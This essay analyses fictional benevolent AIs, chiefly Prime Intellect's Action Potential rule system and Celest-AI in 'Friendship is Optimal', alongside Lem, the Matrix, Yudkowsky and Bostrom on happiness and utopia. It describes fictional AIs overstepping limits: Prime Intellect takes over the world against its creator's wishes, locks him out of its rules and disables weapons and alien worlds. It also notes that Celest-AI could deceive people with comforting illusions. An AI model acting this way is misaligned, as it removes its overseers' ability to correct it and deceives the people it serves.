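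In that hospital, a nurse has just given Caroline a fatal dose of morphine. According to her chart, she could tolerate it, but her regular nurse, AnneMarie Davis, had been stealing her painkillers for years, so Caroline had no tolerance. Prime Intellect is reading the sign outside when her heart stops. It knows almost nothing about medicine and learns by comparing Caroline's body with AnneMarie's. It squeezes her heart until there is a pulse, removes the morphine molecule by molecule and then takes out the tumours. Removing the morphine also brings back her pain, but Prime Intellect doesn't notice.

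The First Law's inaction clause requires Prime Intellect to save Caroline once it knows that she is dying and that it can help. A rule against manipulating her surroundings would forbid the rescue, so the part of the program that enforces the First Law rejects that rule.

On a strict reading, the rule about changing people's bodies should have failed too, because Caroline is unconscious and can't give permission for anything. Her heart may have stopped in the few minutes after the Debugger accepted the rules on bodies and minds and before Lawrence typed the one on surroundings, though Williams doesn't say so. That would explain why only the rule on surroundings failed.

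The rule would have caused trouble even if Lawrence had typed faster. People share their surroundings, so almost anything done for one person changes another's environment. If Prime Intellect cleared the smog over a city, one resident's objection could make that a violation. Prime Intellect would then have had to weigh the objection against everyone's health, and Lawrence had set no rule for doing so.

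Lawrence's one remaining option is to go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers. He thinks there is a good chance this would work, for the moment, and he understands what may follow if he doesn't do it. But he can't bring himself to destroy the machine because he loves it, and he admits to himself that he built it to prove that he could. Six centuries later he tells Caroline that if he had suspected how much power it would gain, he would have pulled the plug and smashed it. He calls this "completely true", but his thoughts in chapter 2 contradict him.

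### From the hospital to a simulated universe

Prime Intellect can't study medicine properly while keeping Caroline alive, so it decides it needs more computing power. It finds discarded silicon crystals in its own building and copies its circuits into one of them, which takes about twenty minutes and produces a machine nearly ten times as powerful as the original. Williams points out that Lawrence would probably have made the same upgrade if he had had the parts. Prime Intellect then uses its new capacity to read a medical encyclopaedia and finds that Caroline's underlying problem is old age, which will kill everyone else too unless someone prevents it.

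The First Law has no limit on distance or number, so the duty that began with one patient now covers every person alive. Mitchell and his colleague Blake come to have the machine switched off, but they are too late. Mitchell aims a gun at Lawrence and pulls the trigger, but the gun disappears instead of firing. Blake calls in a nuclear strike, but Prime Intellect has already replaced every radioactive atom on the planet with a harmless one. It also keeps the nuclear submarines supplied with heat and adjusts their buoyancy to account for the lighter atoms.

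On the same night, which people later call the Night of Miracles, Prime Intellect stops Lawrence from editing the table in the Debugger, though he can still view it. The rules on bodies and minds were among his last changes.

Prime Intellect keeps copying itself. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams includes a scene from an unfinished sequel that shows the machine at about this stage. Its main processor is a cube roughly 600,000 kilometres along each edge, twelve million light-years from the Milky Way. The cube is made of blocks less than two metres wide, each an improved copy of the computer that Lawrence switched on at ChipTec.

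Prime Intellect then brings about what the novel calls the Change, on its own initiative and against Lawrence's wishes. Williams explains in *Technical Background* that he assumed the universe itself is a big computer. Prime Intellect learns to reprogram that computer, rewrites its own software to run on it directly and moves humanity into a simulated world called Cyberspace. People there can have any body they like, or none, and if someone dies, Prime Intellect restores them a moment later.

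The rule against altering people without their permission was in force throughout, but the Change still altered every person alive. The rule didn't prevent this because Lawrence had written it so that Prime Intellect would treat a violation as a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

### How the Action Potential works

After nearly six centuries in Cyberspace, Caroline sets out to find Lawrence, who lives alone on an artificial planet. Visitors must pass a survival test to reach him, and only eight people have passed it in two hundred years. Caroline builds a boat and rows and sails it for 186 days. She has come to accuse him of murdering the inhabitants of other worlds, but she finds a tired man who admits his mistake. Eventually he agrees to show her how Prime Intellect makes decisions.

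For any possible action, and for each of the Three Laws, Prime Intellect computes a number that Williams calls the *Action Potential*:

*Action Potential = impact under the Law of acting ÷ impact under the Law of not acting*

Here "impact" means roughly the amount of harm or disobedience. Prime Intellect holds back when the number is above one, because acting would be worse than doing nothing, and has to act when it is below one. When someone dies in Cyberspace, for example, the First Law number for resurrecting them drops to zero, because bringing them back does no harm and leaving them dead does a great deal.

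Breaking one of Lawrence's accepted rules adds to the top of this fraction. Suppose that a death counts as 100 units of harm and a violation of severity two as 20. (Williams gives no such values.) If Prime Intellect cures a dying woman without her permission, the Action Potential is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2, so it must cure her. The rule would protect her only from unwanted help that prevented less than 20 units of harm. For the Change, both figures grow in proportion to the number of people, so the ratio stays at 0.2 however many people have not consented.

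Lawrence's rules rank the prevention of harm above consent, so a person's refusal can never hold against a large enough benefit. If he had reversed the ranking, Prime Intellect would have had to let Caroline die, because she was in no condition to consent. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would consent, but respect a refusal from a patient who is awake, a distinction that Lawrence's rules don't make.

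Because the Action Potential is a ratio, it also doesn't show how much is at stake. Lawrence once tricked Prime Intellect into displaying the figure for letting him see its rewritten program, and it was 1.065. That could come from 1.065 units of harm against 1, or from 1,065 million against 1,000 million. In this case Lawrence could see that the underlying numbers were enormous, which meant that Prime Intellect was very afraid to show him the program and almost as afraid not to.

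Lawrence has another reason to worry about figures close to one. If acting on a number changes it, the number may cross the line and then cross back, and the program may never settle. In the original machine, one processor after another would have crashed on the problem until none was left. Now billions of copies are arranged in a hierarchy, and a copy that crashes can be restarted only by one above it. No copy can restart the one at the top, which deals with Lawrence and takes a special interest in Caroline.

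### The contract to be left alone

Most First Law questions disappeared after the Change because death is no longer permanent. The closest decisions now come under the Second Law, which requires obedience, and involve the Death Jockeys, people who seek out painful and lethal experiences for sport. Prime Intellect would normally rescue them as soon as they asked, so Caroline negotiated a contract that orders it to ignore any later request for help. The contract lets them risk death, but they still come back after dying.

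A contract that orders Prime Intellect to stay away creates a conflict if the person later asks for help. The Action Potential of stepping in used to be 1.12 in such cases. Breaking the contract was slightly worse than ignoring the plea, so Prime Intellect kept to the contract.

Then Caroline drove AnneMarie insane under a contract that had no time limit. AnneMarie, the nurse who had stolen her painkillers, ended up doing nothing but having Prime Intellect stimulate the pleasure centres of her brain. Prime Intellect began to doubt whether she was still human, and the figure for contracts fell to 0.99. If it had stayed there, anyone could have escaped from a contract by asking, and the contracts would have been worthless. Death Jockeys had to specify time limits from then on, which made Prime Intellect confident that the same thing wouldn't happen again so quickly, and the figure rose to 1.06.

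These changes are small. If breaking a contract always counts as 112 units, AnneMarie's breakdown raised the figure for ignoring the plea from 100 units to about 113, and the time limit lowered it to about 106. By moving an estimate 13 per cent, one person's breakdown altered the rights of everyone in Cyberspace, including people who had signed contracts without any trouble and had no say in the change.

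The time limit is still the most successful repair in the novel. It keeps people from being trapped indefinitely and leaves them free to take the risks they want. It also shows that Prime Intellect can accept a compromise. But the system had almost no margin before the repair and has even less now that the figure has fallen from 1.12 to 1.06, closer to one.

### Who counts as human

The First and Second Laws both concern "human beings", a term Lawrence defined to exclude animals and aliens. He presumably had no reason to think about aliens when he built the computer, but at the time of the Change, life existed on some 400 other worlds, and their inhabitants greatly outnumbered humanity. Prime Intellect classed them as a threat because they might one day learn to do to people what people had done to them, so it switched them off. Lawrence insists they are only inactive but admits they will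 probably never run again, and Caroline says this makes them dead.

The aliens posed a very small risk of very great harm, and the First Law gave Prime Intellect no reason not to switch them off. The decision depended on whether "human" included aliens, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each of the 400 worlds had Earth's population, and that the Change would save everyone on Earth but stop all the others. If aliens count as human, the Action Potential is about 400 and Prime Intellect must leave the universe alone, but if they don't, it is close to zero and Prime Intellect must go ahead. Prime Intellect could have found a way to save humanity without stopping anyone else, but it had no reason to look for one.

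Identifying humans became harder for Prime Intellect after the Change. Before it, Prime Intellect could recognise a person by human DNA, a sufficiently complex brain and the use of language. In Cyberspace, many people turned themselves into animals or gave up bodies altogether, and Prime Intellect had to decide whether the Laws still covered them. Lawrence thinks it settled on a historical test, in which a person starts as a human body, becomes a mind and may then take any form. Whatever its form, the mind keeps having desires and asking Prime Intellect to satisfy them.

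Caroline sees at once that Prime Intellect's definition of a human being is circular. The Laws tell it what to do for human beings, but it defines human beings as those it serves under the Laws. Lawrence agrees and says that Prime Intellect has only rough guidelines and has never worked out exactly who counts as human.

A fixed definition of "human" would not obviously have been better. If Prime Intellect had kept to human DNA, anyone who became a tiger for an afternoon would have lost its protection, and it might have switched them off as it did the aliens. The looser test protects people who change themselves, but as Lawrence puts it, "The weirder humans get, the more human the aliens look." The aliens also have minds and desires, so the looser test makes them harder to exclude.

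### Asking for one neuron at a time

Lawrence's ban on interpreting minds seems to be the one rule that worked as he intended. He meant it to stop a machine from working out for itself which neurons do what, then using that knowledge to predict or control people. Prime Intellect still obeys it nearly six hundred years later.

But someone can ask Prime Intellect to stimulate a particular neuron, a physical act that requires no interpretation because the person has specified it. By trying one neuron after another and reporting which ones feel good, people can find the pleasure centres of their own brains. Prime Intellect keeps the list without having to understand what it is for, and the result is the map of the mind that the rule was supposed to prevent.

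None of the other rules stops people from choosing endless pleasure. The rule on bodies allows any change the person agrees to, and the Second Law requires Prime Intellect to carry out the request. Once people have adjusted everything to the maximum, they never do anything else, but they are alive, safe and free of pain. The First Law could forbid the change only if endless pleasure counted as harm.

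The ban on interpreting minds may also make the problem harder to settle. The obvious way to find out whether AnneMarie is still a person in any meaningful sense would be to examine her mind, but Prime Intellect isn't allowed to do that. It can only go by her behaviour, which consists of wanting more of the same. She clearly passes its circular test for being human, since she has a desire and Prime Intellect satisfies it. Lawrence says that Prime Intellect does consider people like her human, but that it has doubts.

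A narrower request could have caused much less damage. Prime Intellect might have agreed to stimulate the neurons for an hour and then stopped to ask again, similar to the time limit for Death Jockeys. Nobody in the chapter suggests this. Lawrence can no longer add rules, and the people who might have asked for a limit don't want one.

### How Caroline talks the figure down to 0.999

Lawrence also shows Caroline the Action Potential for reversing the Change, which has been falling for 590 years. When she drove AnneMarie insane, it dropped at once from 37 to about 12, and it is now 4.6. He says much of the figure comes from the aliens, who look more human every year. The rest comes from people who may have stopped being human, because if they have, Prime Intellect has in effect allowed them to die.

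Prime Intellect can hear the conversation, and Caroline starts speaking to it directly. Williams gives no formula for the figures that follow, but a simple model shows what they imply. Suppose that reversing the Change would kill everyone who is still human, and that keeping it means losing everyone who has stopped being human or will. If *q* is the share of people lost by keeping the Change, the Action Potential is (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

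| What has just happened | Action Potential | Value of *q* in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Caroline has not yet spoken to Prime Intellect | 4.6 | 18% |
| She says she hasn't considered herself human since the Change | 3.8 | 21% |
| She says it is too late for people like AnneMarie | 3.2 | 24% |
| She says that nobody returns from neural stimulation, and that Prime Intellect will have to help more people into it | 2.8 | 26% |
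| She says that everybody will end up there eventually | 1.4 | 42% |
| She concludes that the Change will cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 | 47% |
| Lawrence says he agrees with her | 1.002 | 49.95% |
| Lawrence asks Prime Intellect to find and stimulate his own pleasure centres | 0.999 | 50.03% |

The model leaves out the aliens. If Prime Intellect had come to treat them as even slightly human, it would have reached 0.999 with fewer people lost. Either way, hardly anything in Cyberspace changes during the conversation. Nobody dies, and the number of people like AnneMarie stays the same until Lawrence's last request. Caroline changes how Prime Intellect classifies people it has been looking after for centuries.

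Her most effective statement is that everybody will eventually succumb, which cuts the figure by half. Her reasoning is sound if each person faces a constant risk, however small, and nobody ever comes back. If one per cent of the remaining people succumbed every century, 37 per cent would be left after 10,000 years and about one in 23,000 after 100,000 years.

But the risk of giving in to constant pleasure may not be fixed. The people most drawn to it will probably try it early, and those who remain may be the ones who find the idea repulsive. If their risk keeps falling fast enough, some will never give in, however long they live. Lawrence and Caroline have both avoided it for nearly 600 years, which is some evidence against her claim. Prime Intellect could have asked how many people had given in each century and whether the rate was falling. Instead it takes the word of one unhappy woman,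 partly because it has long treated her as a sign of how humanity is doing.

Caroline's opening claim, that to be human you need something to fight, resist or work for, is also weaker than its effect suggests. By that standard, a contented person with a private income would not be human. She is describing a life she finds pointless, and a person can have a pointless life without being dead. Prime Intellect can't make this distinction because its only categories are people the Laws cover and things they don't, so it can't record that someone is human, alive and badly off.

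Lawrence makes his final request to push the figure below one, and it does. He has just accepted Caroline's view that the end is coming anyway and that waiting for it is no way to live. Prime Intellect counts him as another person heading for the trap. It can't look into his mind to find out why he is asking, because he told it not to on the day it started to grow.

At 0.999, the First Law compels the top copy of Prime Intellect to reverse the Change, which it cannot do. Lawrence has already warned Caroline that there are no longer enough resources to restore the old universe. The house disappears, the island goes bare, and Caroline's thoughts and then her body dissolve into symbols she doesn't recognise.

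### Williams's own diagnosis

Williams sets the Change in about 1988 and says Lawrence didn't know about later ideas on how to give an AI safe goals. Williams finds the design "under-engineered" by the standard of those ideas. The Three Laws don't distinguish between short-term goals, which might apply to a single project, and "supergoals", which define what the machine exists for. Prime Intellect has no ethical system of its own and understands its duties in terms of what people want at the moment. Williams thinks this might be enough for a computer that only has to hold a convincing conversation, but not for one with godlike power.

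The history of the contract supports him. Prime Intellect handles requests one at a time and notices a pattern only after someone like AnneMarie has been lost. A machine with a standing purpose, such as keeping people capable of running their own lives, would have had a reason to hesitate at the first request for a neuron. Still, somebody has to write a supergoal, and Lawrence could have repeated his mistakes in writing one. He put preventing harm at the top of his list, and it went wrong because of what he meant by "harm" and "human".

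Williams also blames the inventor. Lawrence doesn't seem to have much of an ethical system himself, and he knowingly lets the machine get out of control when he might still have stopped it. Williams finds him especially culpable because the design would have let him install something better. Lawrence got the Debugger to accept two rules in a few minutes, under pressure. Before that, he had a working machine for about a month and spent much of that time on television. The wider question of how people can keep the ability to repair an AI doesn't depend on his character, but an inventor who tested the difficult cases first would have had a much better chance.

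Even with more goals and better ethics, Williams doubts that a machine as powerful as Prime Intellect could avoid all mistakes, because its understanding and control would both have to be perfect. Since the consequences of its mistakes grow with its power, he wants its ethical system to include rules for managing risk. Prime Intellect manages one risk carefully when it switches off the aliens, but it considers only the danger to humans.

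Williams doesn't offer the machinery as a prediction. He writes that he can't see how anyone could begin to build Asimov's Laws into a computer until the technology was quite mature. He expects that people will have to educate real thinking machines through something like a childhood, and he doubts their makers will understand them well enough to add anything like the registers that display the Action Potential. The plot needs those registers because without them Caroline wouldn't know that her argument was working.

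### The last chapter may not be real

In chapter 8, Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty natural world, apparently without their immortality. They have to work to survive, and they have children. If the ending is taken at face value, Prime Intellect has broken down and the two have begun the human race again. That reading fits Williams's belief that people are happier when they have something to accomplish.

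There are reasons to doubt that Prime Intellect really undid the Change. Lawrence had predicted that everything would most likely lock up and nothing would ever happen again, so if two people can walk about and grow food, something must still be running their world. But he had also said that there weren't enough resources to undo the Change completely, and a planet with two people on it could be as much of the old universe as Prime Intellect was able to restore.

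In his notes, Williams leaves open whether Prime Intellect really broke down. He imagines an unwritten chapter 9 in which the pair wake up in Cyberspace. In that version, Prime Intellect never broke down, and it built the empty world as an experiment in keeping people happy over the long term, after learning that it can't rely entirely on what they think they need. For the sequel, Williams assumes that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace, though he adds that it won't be quite that simple.

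The version in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up is more worrying. Until then, Prime Intellect's main weakness was that it gave people whatever they asked for. A machine that had learned to look past people's requests might have saved AnneMarie, but it would also have put Caroline and Lawrence through a lifetime of hardship without telling them it was simulated. Williams expects that Caroline would be furious when she found out. One solution he suggests is a "controlled forgetting", which would leave her as unable to object as Sledge was after his operation.

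## Why a world that grants every wish may leave people unhappy

In the empty world of the novel's last chapter, Caroline and Lawrence find that another day of life is worth working for. Williams explains in his notes that this is because they can't be sure of having it. They had been miserable in Cyberspace, where every day was guaranteed.

Underhill complained that the humanoids forbade him nearly everything, whereas Prime Intellect allows people nearly everything and will even fetch it for them. Such a world might still fail its inhabitants because people need difficulty, risk or achievement, which are rare when they can have anything by asking. If so, an AI could always do exactly what people asked and still leave them badly off.

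### The bored card counters

Williams mainly argues that "fun and happiness are states, but life is a process". An AI can put someone into either state. But he thinks people enjoy even a task like solving a Rubik's Cube because completing it changes them, whereas being given a solved cube would not.

Williams had seen the problem in casinos. A card counter at blackjack keeps track of which cards have been dealt and bets more when the remaining ones favour the player. Williams sat with people who had practised until they could count without thinking, and who could barely contain their boredom while they won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They knew from their spreadsheets that every dramatic win or loss was only a brief fluctuation in a long-term gain.

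Someone who lives forever will eventually get almost no enjoyment from a game if she enjoys only her improvement at it and her skill has a limit. Suppose that each session of blackjack closes half the gap between a player's skill and complete mastery. If she starts at 0 and mastery is 100, the first session gives her 50 points of enjoyment, the second 25 and the third 12.5. After ten sessions she has had 99.9 points in total, and playing forever would only bring the total to 100.

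The player could take up another game, but Williams thinks that immortals who keep growing must eventually run out of room, whether they grow by enlarging their minds or by having children. A stable immortal life would therefore need what he calls "un-growth", perhaps a gradual forgetting or a periodic reset. If the player forgets half her skill after every session, it soon swings between about 33 and 67 points. She can keep gaining 33 points per session for as long as she likes, but she loses 33 between sessions. If losing skill hurts as much as gaining it pleases, she gets no net pleasure. Williams admits that people would dislike any effective form of un-growth, and suggests that they may have to accept this in exchange for a practically infinite amount of pleasure.

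The argument assumes that people enjoy only improvement, which is doubtful. Most people eat breakfast every day without getting better at it, and they still look forward to it. The card counters also kept playing after the fun ran out because they were making money. In Cyberspace, they could have left and done something else, such as learning the cello.

Williams adds that rich people are often miserable, and that some with a hundred million dollars risk jail to get another hundred million. He thinks people are restless because restlessness helped their ancestors survive and have children. That may explain why people strive, but it doesn't show that striving is good for them, and the millionaires he describes strive constantly without becoming happy.

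Not every frustrated ambition deserves help. Williams lists Lawrence, who can't fix the computer, and Fred, who can't kill anybody, among the people in the novel who can no longer grow in a direction that interests them.

### Tonight's wish and the next thousand evenings

Prime Intellect gives people what they want at the moment, so their boredom may come from its focus on the short term rather than from having their wishes granted. Suppose Gay, the girl who gave up the violin in "With Folded Hands", lives in Cyberspace, and Prime Intellect asks her each evening what she would like to do. Effortless entertainment is worth 6 to her. Violin practice is worth 5, but every evening of practice makes each later one worth 0.01 more.

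She chooses entertainment on the first evening. Because she never practises, practice never becomes more attractive, and she makes the same choice every night. After a thousand evenings she has 6,000 points, but she would have 9,995 if she had practised every time.

Nobody refused her anything, and she meant every wish. If Prime Intellect had asked her to choose once for all thousand evenings and shown her the two totals, she would have picked the violin. So at least some of the boredom in Cyberspace comes from granting wishes one at a time, and an AI that considered longer periods could avoid it.

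But one evening in the second month, when Gay is tired, she will ask that AI to forget the violin and put on a show. If it agrees, she is back where she started, and if it refuses, it is overriding her for her own good, as the humanoids did. The Death Jockeys' contracts were meant to bind people to their earlier wishes, and they needed a time limit to be safe.

The people in the novel who stimulate their own pleasure centres are a harder case, because they aren't bored. If unhappiness were the only thing wrong with Cyberspace, it would have succeeded with them. Williams considers having AIs rewire everybody to be content with an unchanging life, which he calls the short solution, but he objects that such people might no longer be human, or even alive. He therefore cares about something besides happiness, which an AI that measured only happiness would miss.

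### The nail in the boot

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem wrote a comedy about trying to measure happiness, *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, which Michael Kandel translated into English in 1973. In it, the inventor Trurl complains to his friend Klapaucius that they have made peace between kingdoms and defeated tyrants but have never produced Absolute Happiness. Klapaucius replies that one can ease the cares of life and see that justice is done, but no machinery can create happiness.

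Trurl decides to build new beings whose only function is to be happy. The first, the Contemplator, is a machine that delights in whatever it perceives. It claims to be a complete success, but a burning house would delight it as much as a sunset, so its happiness doesn't indicate whether anything good is happening. Trurl then makes miniature societies, which disappoint him too.

To compare his results, he uses a unit based on the relief a walker feels on removing a nail from a boot after several miles. This is a reasonable choice if he only wants to record how people feel. It would be a terrible objective, because the easiest way to produce a lot of relief is to cause people pain first.

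*Mathematics as a Tool for Literary Analysis. Measuring Happiness* (2019) uses Lem's definition of happiness as the basis for a mathematical model and a computer simulation. A follow-up, *Measure Happiness* (2024), limits the model to how intensely one person feels happiness in different situations. It does not compare happiness between people, which Trurl would need to do to say that one society is happier than another.

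*Futurologie und Pessimismus* (Gräfrath, 2003) traces Klapaucius's deeper objections to the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. Before making happy creatures for their own sake, Trurl would have to prove that not existing is worse than existing. Their happiness also could not make up for the suffering of others, just as a calm day does not undo yesterday's storm. If Klapaucius is right, no amount of happiness would show that Trurl had done any good.

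Klapaucius learned his caution in an earlier tale, which Gräfrath also describes. He went looking for the civilisation that had reached the highest possible level of development, and found a few hundred beings who lay on jewelled cushions in a filthy desert, scratching themselves and picking their noses. He built a computer to model a better outcome, but it produced the same one. A machine from that civilisation told him it had tried and failed 64,513 times to make others happy. Success seemed to require changing people's characters first, which the machine considered psychic murder, since different people would then enjoy the happiness. Ruth's treatment with euphoride in *The Humanoids* comes close to such a change.

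Klapaucius still wanted to try again, so they tried Altruizine, a drug meant to guarantee sympathy by transmitting each person's feelings to everyone within four hundred paces. Someone put it in a town's drinking water. Six men who could feel an old man's toothache held him down and pulled out his teeth until they found the rotten one. A crowd in tears drove a new widow out of town with stones because they could not bear her grief.

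The drug worked as designed, and the neighbours shared the widow's pain. This gave them a strong reason to reduce the pain they felt. After they failed to comfort her, moving her more than four hundred paces away reduced it just as well as comforting her would have. She grieved as much as before, but nobody else felt it.

Gräfrath quotes Schopenhauer's view that literature can depict only the struggle for happiness, because lasting happiness does not exist. A less gloomy explanation is that contented people may make dull characters even if their lives are not dull. If so, Lem's paradises had to fail for the sake of the comedy.

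### Two explanations for the first Matrix

The Matrix films include a paradise that fails before the story starts. Machines keep people in pods as a source of power and occupy their minds with a simulated world. The machines aren't benevolent, but they had a practical reason to please their captives, who died in large numbers when they rejected the simulation.

In *The Matrix* (1999), Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, tells a prisoner that the first Matrix was a perfect world where nobody suffered. "No one would accept the program," he says. Some thought the machines lacked the language to describe a perfect world, which would make the failure a case of value misspecification. Smith believes that humans define reality by suffering, so they kept trying to wake up from a dream that had none.

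*The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) gives a different explanation. The Architect, who designed the simulation, says that after the first version failed, he rebuilt it to resemble human history, with all its horrors, and that this failed too. The Oracle, a program made to study the human mind, then found that about 99 per cent of test subjects accepted the simulation if they had a choice, even one they were barely aware of.

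Together the two speeches describe something like an experiment:

| World | Suffering | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Architect's first version | No | No | Rejected |
| His second version | Yes | No | Rejected |
| The Oracle's version | Yes | Yes | About 99 per cent accept |
| A paradise with a choice | No | Yes | Neither speaker mentions a test |

Agent Smith's explanation in *The Matrix* is that people rejected the first, perfect world because it lacked suffering. The Architect's second version counts against this, because it included suffering and still failed. Suffering might still be necessary along with choice, and only a world with choice but no suffering could settle that. "San Junipero" comes close to such a world, since its visitors choose a pleasant one.

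Cypher, a rebel in the first film who has escaped from the simulation, contradicts Smith. He arranges to go back as someone rich and important, and asks to remember nothing. He wants comfort and doesn't mind that it is unreal.

The acceptance figure is also easy to misread, because it counts everyone who stays connected, whether or not they are happy. A choice that people hardly know they have does not help those who want to leave. In a population of a billion, the one per cent who do not accept would number ten million. Those who get out gather in a city called Zion, which the machines have already destroyed five times.

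### Fun Theory

Describing a paradise that wouldn't fail is harder than explaining why others do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to describe one in a series of essays completed in January 2009. According to LessWrong's *fun theory* page, the aim was to let people go on enjoying life when all their needs are easily met.

*31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) condenses the essays into advice for novelists and futurists. Yudkowsky suggests imagining an ordinary day some months after people first hear the good news about their new world. Streets of gold and no more work sound wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but perhaps less so after two months of living that way. Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, so a good world should remove drudgery to make room for better challenges. He also wants people to do things with their own minds and bodies, or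 with tools they understand, and to become stronger over time.

Yudkowsky's rule about novelty, which improves on the blackjack example, is that people get bored when new experiences arrive more slowly than they can learn the general pattern. Cleverer people therefore get bored sooner. A player who closed 90 per cent of the remaining gap in each session would have 99 of her 100 points after two sessions. But she could also enjoy problems she couldn't have understood before, so Yudkowsky wants intelligence to grow at a moderate rate. Williams is entirely unconvinced that people will find fulfilment in greater intelligence.

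Yudkowsky offers a middle course between Smith's view of suffering and a world without pain. Mistakes could still hurt, but in proportion. Someone who touched a hot stove would get a painful blister, but nobody would spend life in a wheelchair because of two seconds' inattention. He leaves open whether abolishing pain altogether might be better, and says only that fiction can't take that path.

Yudkowsky does not think pleasant feelings are all that matters. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls a futurist who predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible but said he would make sure never to take them, because he wanted to discover something, not just feel that he had.

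The laws are thoughtful guesses drawn from video games, fiction and the life of hunter-gatherers, and some of them conflict. For example, people should run their own lives, but a world that constantly offers them dangerous temptations may harm them. Yudkowsky leaves the reader to work out how to satisfy all the laws at once, and an AI would need to know how before it could use the list as an objective.

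### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world that has solved its practical problems, with technology about as advanced as it can be. People there have no need to work, and Bostrom argues that much of leisure would lose its point as well. People exercise partly to be fit, but a drug could make them fit. A machine could choose their clothes better than they can, put knowledge directly into their brains and perhaps look after their children better.

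He calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and this wider loss "deep redundancy." Gay suffers from deep redundancy, since the violin was never her job.

Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a life that is in fact boring. Advanced technology could remove the feeling, as euphoride did for Ruth, so for him the serious worry is the boring life. He offers several answers to it. Pleasure would still be worth having, and so would rich experiences such as contemplating beauty or truth. People could also do things for their own sake or adopt artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that carried it there would be no help.

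His last defence is that other people and tradition can give someone a task that only they can do. If Gay's mother wants to hear her daughter play, a better performance by a humanoid won't satisfy her. This answers Gay's despair more directly than any promise of new hobbies, but it wouldn't make her the great musician she had wanted to be.

The philosopher Bernard Suits made artificial purposes central to *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued that people who had everything would spend their lives playing games. One of his utopians builds houses although machines can supply them, and another works on scientific problems that computers have already solved. Suits imagines such people eventually deciding that a life of only games is hardly worth living, and persuading themselves that their houses and discoveries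 are needed. Kobiela (2022) places Lem's thinking within Suits's types of utopia. One of the societies Kobiela discusses lives inside an "ethicsphere", an intelligent environment that protects everyone's safety.

### If the AI made life difficult again

An AI could easily challenge people by setting problems at the right level for each person, refereeing contests and refusing to give hints. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the 1990s, and millions of people still play, because their tournaments exclude computers. That is some reason to think Gay didn't have to give up.

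Chess players can stop whenever they like, but that freedom becomes a problem when a challenge is supposed to fill a life. Yudkowsky argues that an offer to bypass a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who firmly refuses. A climber who knows that the AI will lift her off the mountain when she asks faces a different challenge from one who has to get herself down. If the AI promised to ignore her requests, the danger would return, and she might die while it watched. Her family could fairly object that it let her die to preserve her sense of achievement.

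The AI could instead make the danger look real and secretly protect Caroline from it. Prime Intellect does roughly this in Williams's unwritten chapter 9. Caroline could object that the AI could have ended her struggle at any moment, and she would have reason to doubt whatever happened to her afterwards.

Lem wrote a comic version of the same remedy. As Gräfrath recounts, Trurl visits a planet where nobody does any work and machines try to force their benefits on him. He meets the last philosopher, hiding in a cave from the general bliss, and they agree that the planet needs giant shields against happiness and a device to make things less perfect and more complicated. Gräfrath points out that they want to use more technology to solve a problem that technology caused. Somebody using the device would also have to decide how complicated to make other people's lives.

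Yudkowsky would rather have a world with the same stable rules for everyone and no AI adjusting individual lives. Its designers would focus on choosing good rules at the start. People could plan, take risks and fail without suspecting that someone had arranged the failure for their benefit. But a more attentive AI could have rescued them, and anyone the rules treated badly would want to know why the AI had not stepped in.

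People can give each other difficulties that no AI has to invent. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* describes groups of players exploring dungeons in an online game. Each player had a role that the others relied on, and could leave to join another group. Although the designers had invented the monsters, a healer who stopped paying attention let down real people. Her group would no longer need her, though, if someone offered them an AI that healed perfectly.

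## Consent that the AI can engineer in Friendship is Optimal

The AI that runs Equestria Online, the main game in Iceman's novella, invents companions who depend on players so that the players feel needed. David, a lonely student, meets a shy unicorn called Butterscotch and advises her on how to deal with a bully. When he later moves into the game permanently, the AI upgrades Butterscotch into a complete mind and removes the constant bullying from her past.

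The AI is called Celest-AI because it plays Princess Celestia, the ruler in *My Little Pony*. Its maker, Hanna, runs the game company Hofvarpnir Studios and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. According to TV Tropes' page on *Friendship is Optimal*, she had made an earlier AI called Loki for another game, and the company shut it down when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. She gives Celest-AI a kinder objective, to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies, and forbids it to upload people or alter their minds without their consent.

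Hanna is in a hurry because other people are building AIs too. A depressed programmer accidentally makes one that plans to release a plague and twist every human face into something like a smile, and Celest-AI destroys it. According to TV Tropes, the story hints that Hanna knows roughly what Celest-AI will do and considers it the best outcome available. The site also accuses her of tunnel vision, because she was rich enough to build any AI she thought necessary, including one without ponies.

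### What each part of the objective causes

"Satisfy values" is the best part of the objective. The humanoids kept people safe whether or not they wanted it, and Prime Intellect granted whatever people asked for at the time. Celest-AI examines a person's whole mind to work out what they care about. It gives newcomers the ability to walk on four legs, but makes David learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values doing so. Gay would probably have kept playing the violin under Celest-AI.

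Celest-AI's instruction to satisfy people's values doesn't specify whether a value is satisfied when something is true or when the person believes it is. By the end, one of Hanna's strongest values is not having made a terrible mistake. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page where fans work out what the story implies, notes that Celest-AI can satisfy that value. It could also show a comforting illusion to anyone who worries about the world outside. Celest-AI rarely lies outright because it needs people to trust it, but it has less reason to avoid lying once nobody can check.

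The phrase doesn't exclude cruel values either. In *Friendship is Optimal: Caelum Est Conterrens*, Chatoyance's sequel to Iceman's story, Celest-AI tells a newcomer, "I do not judge, Lavender, I provide." It can create ponies who make perfect victims for someone who enjoys hurting others. According to the fans' page, Iceman has pointed out that it might design some of these ponies to enjoy being hurt.

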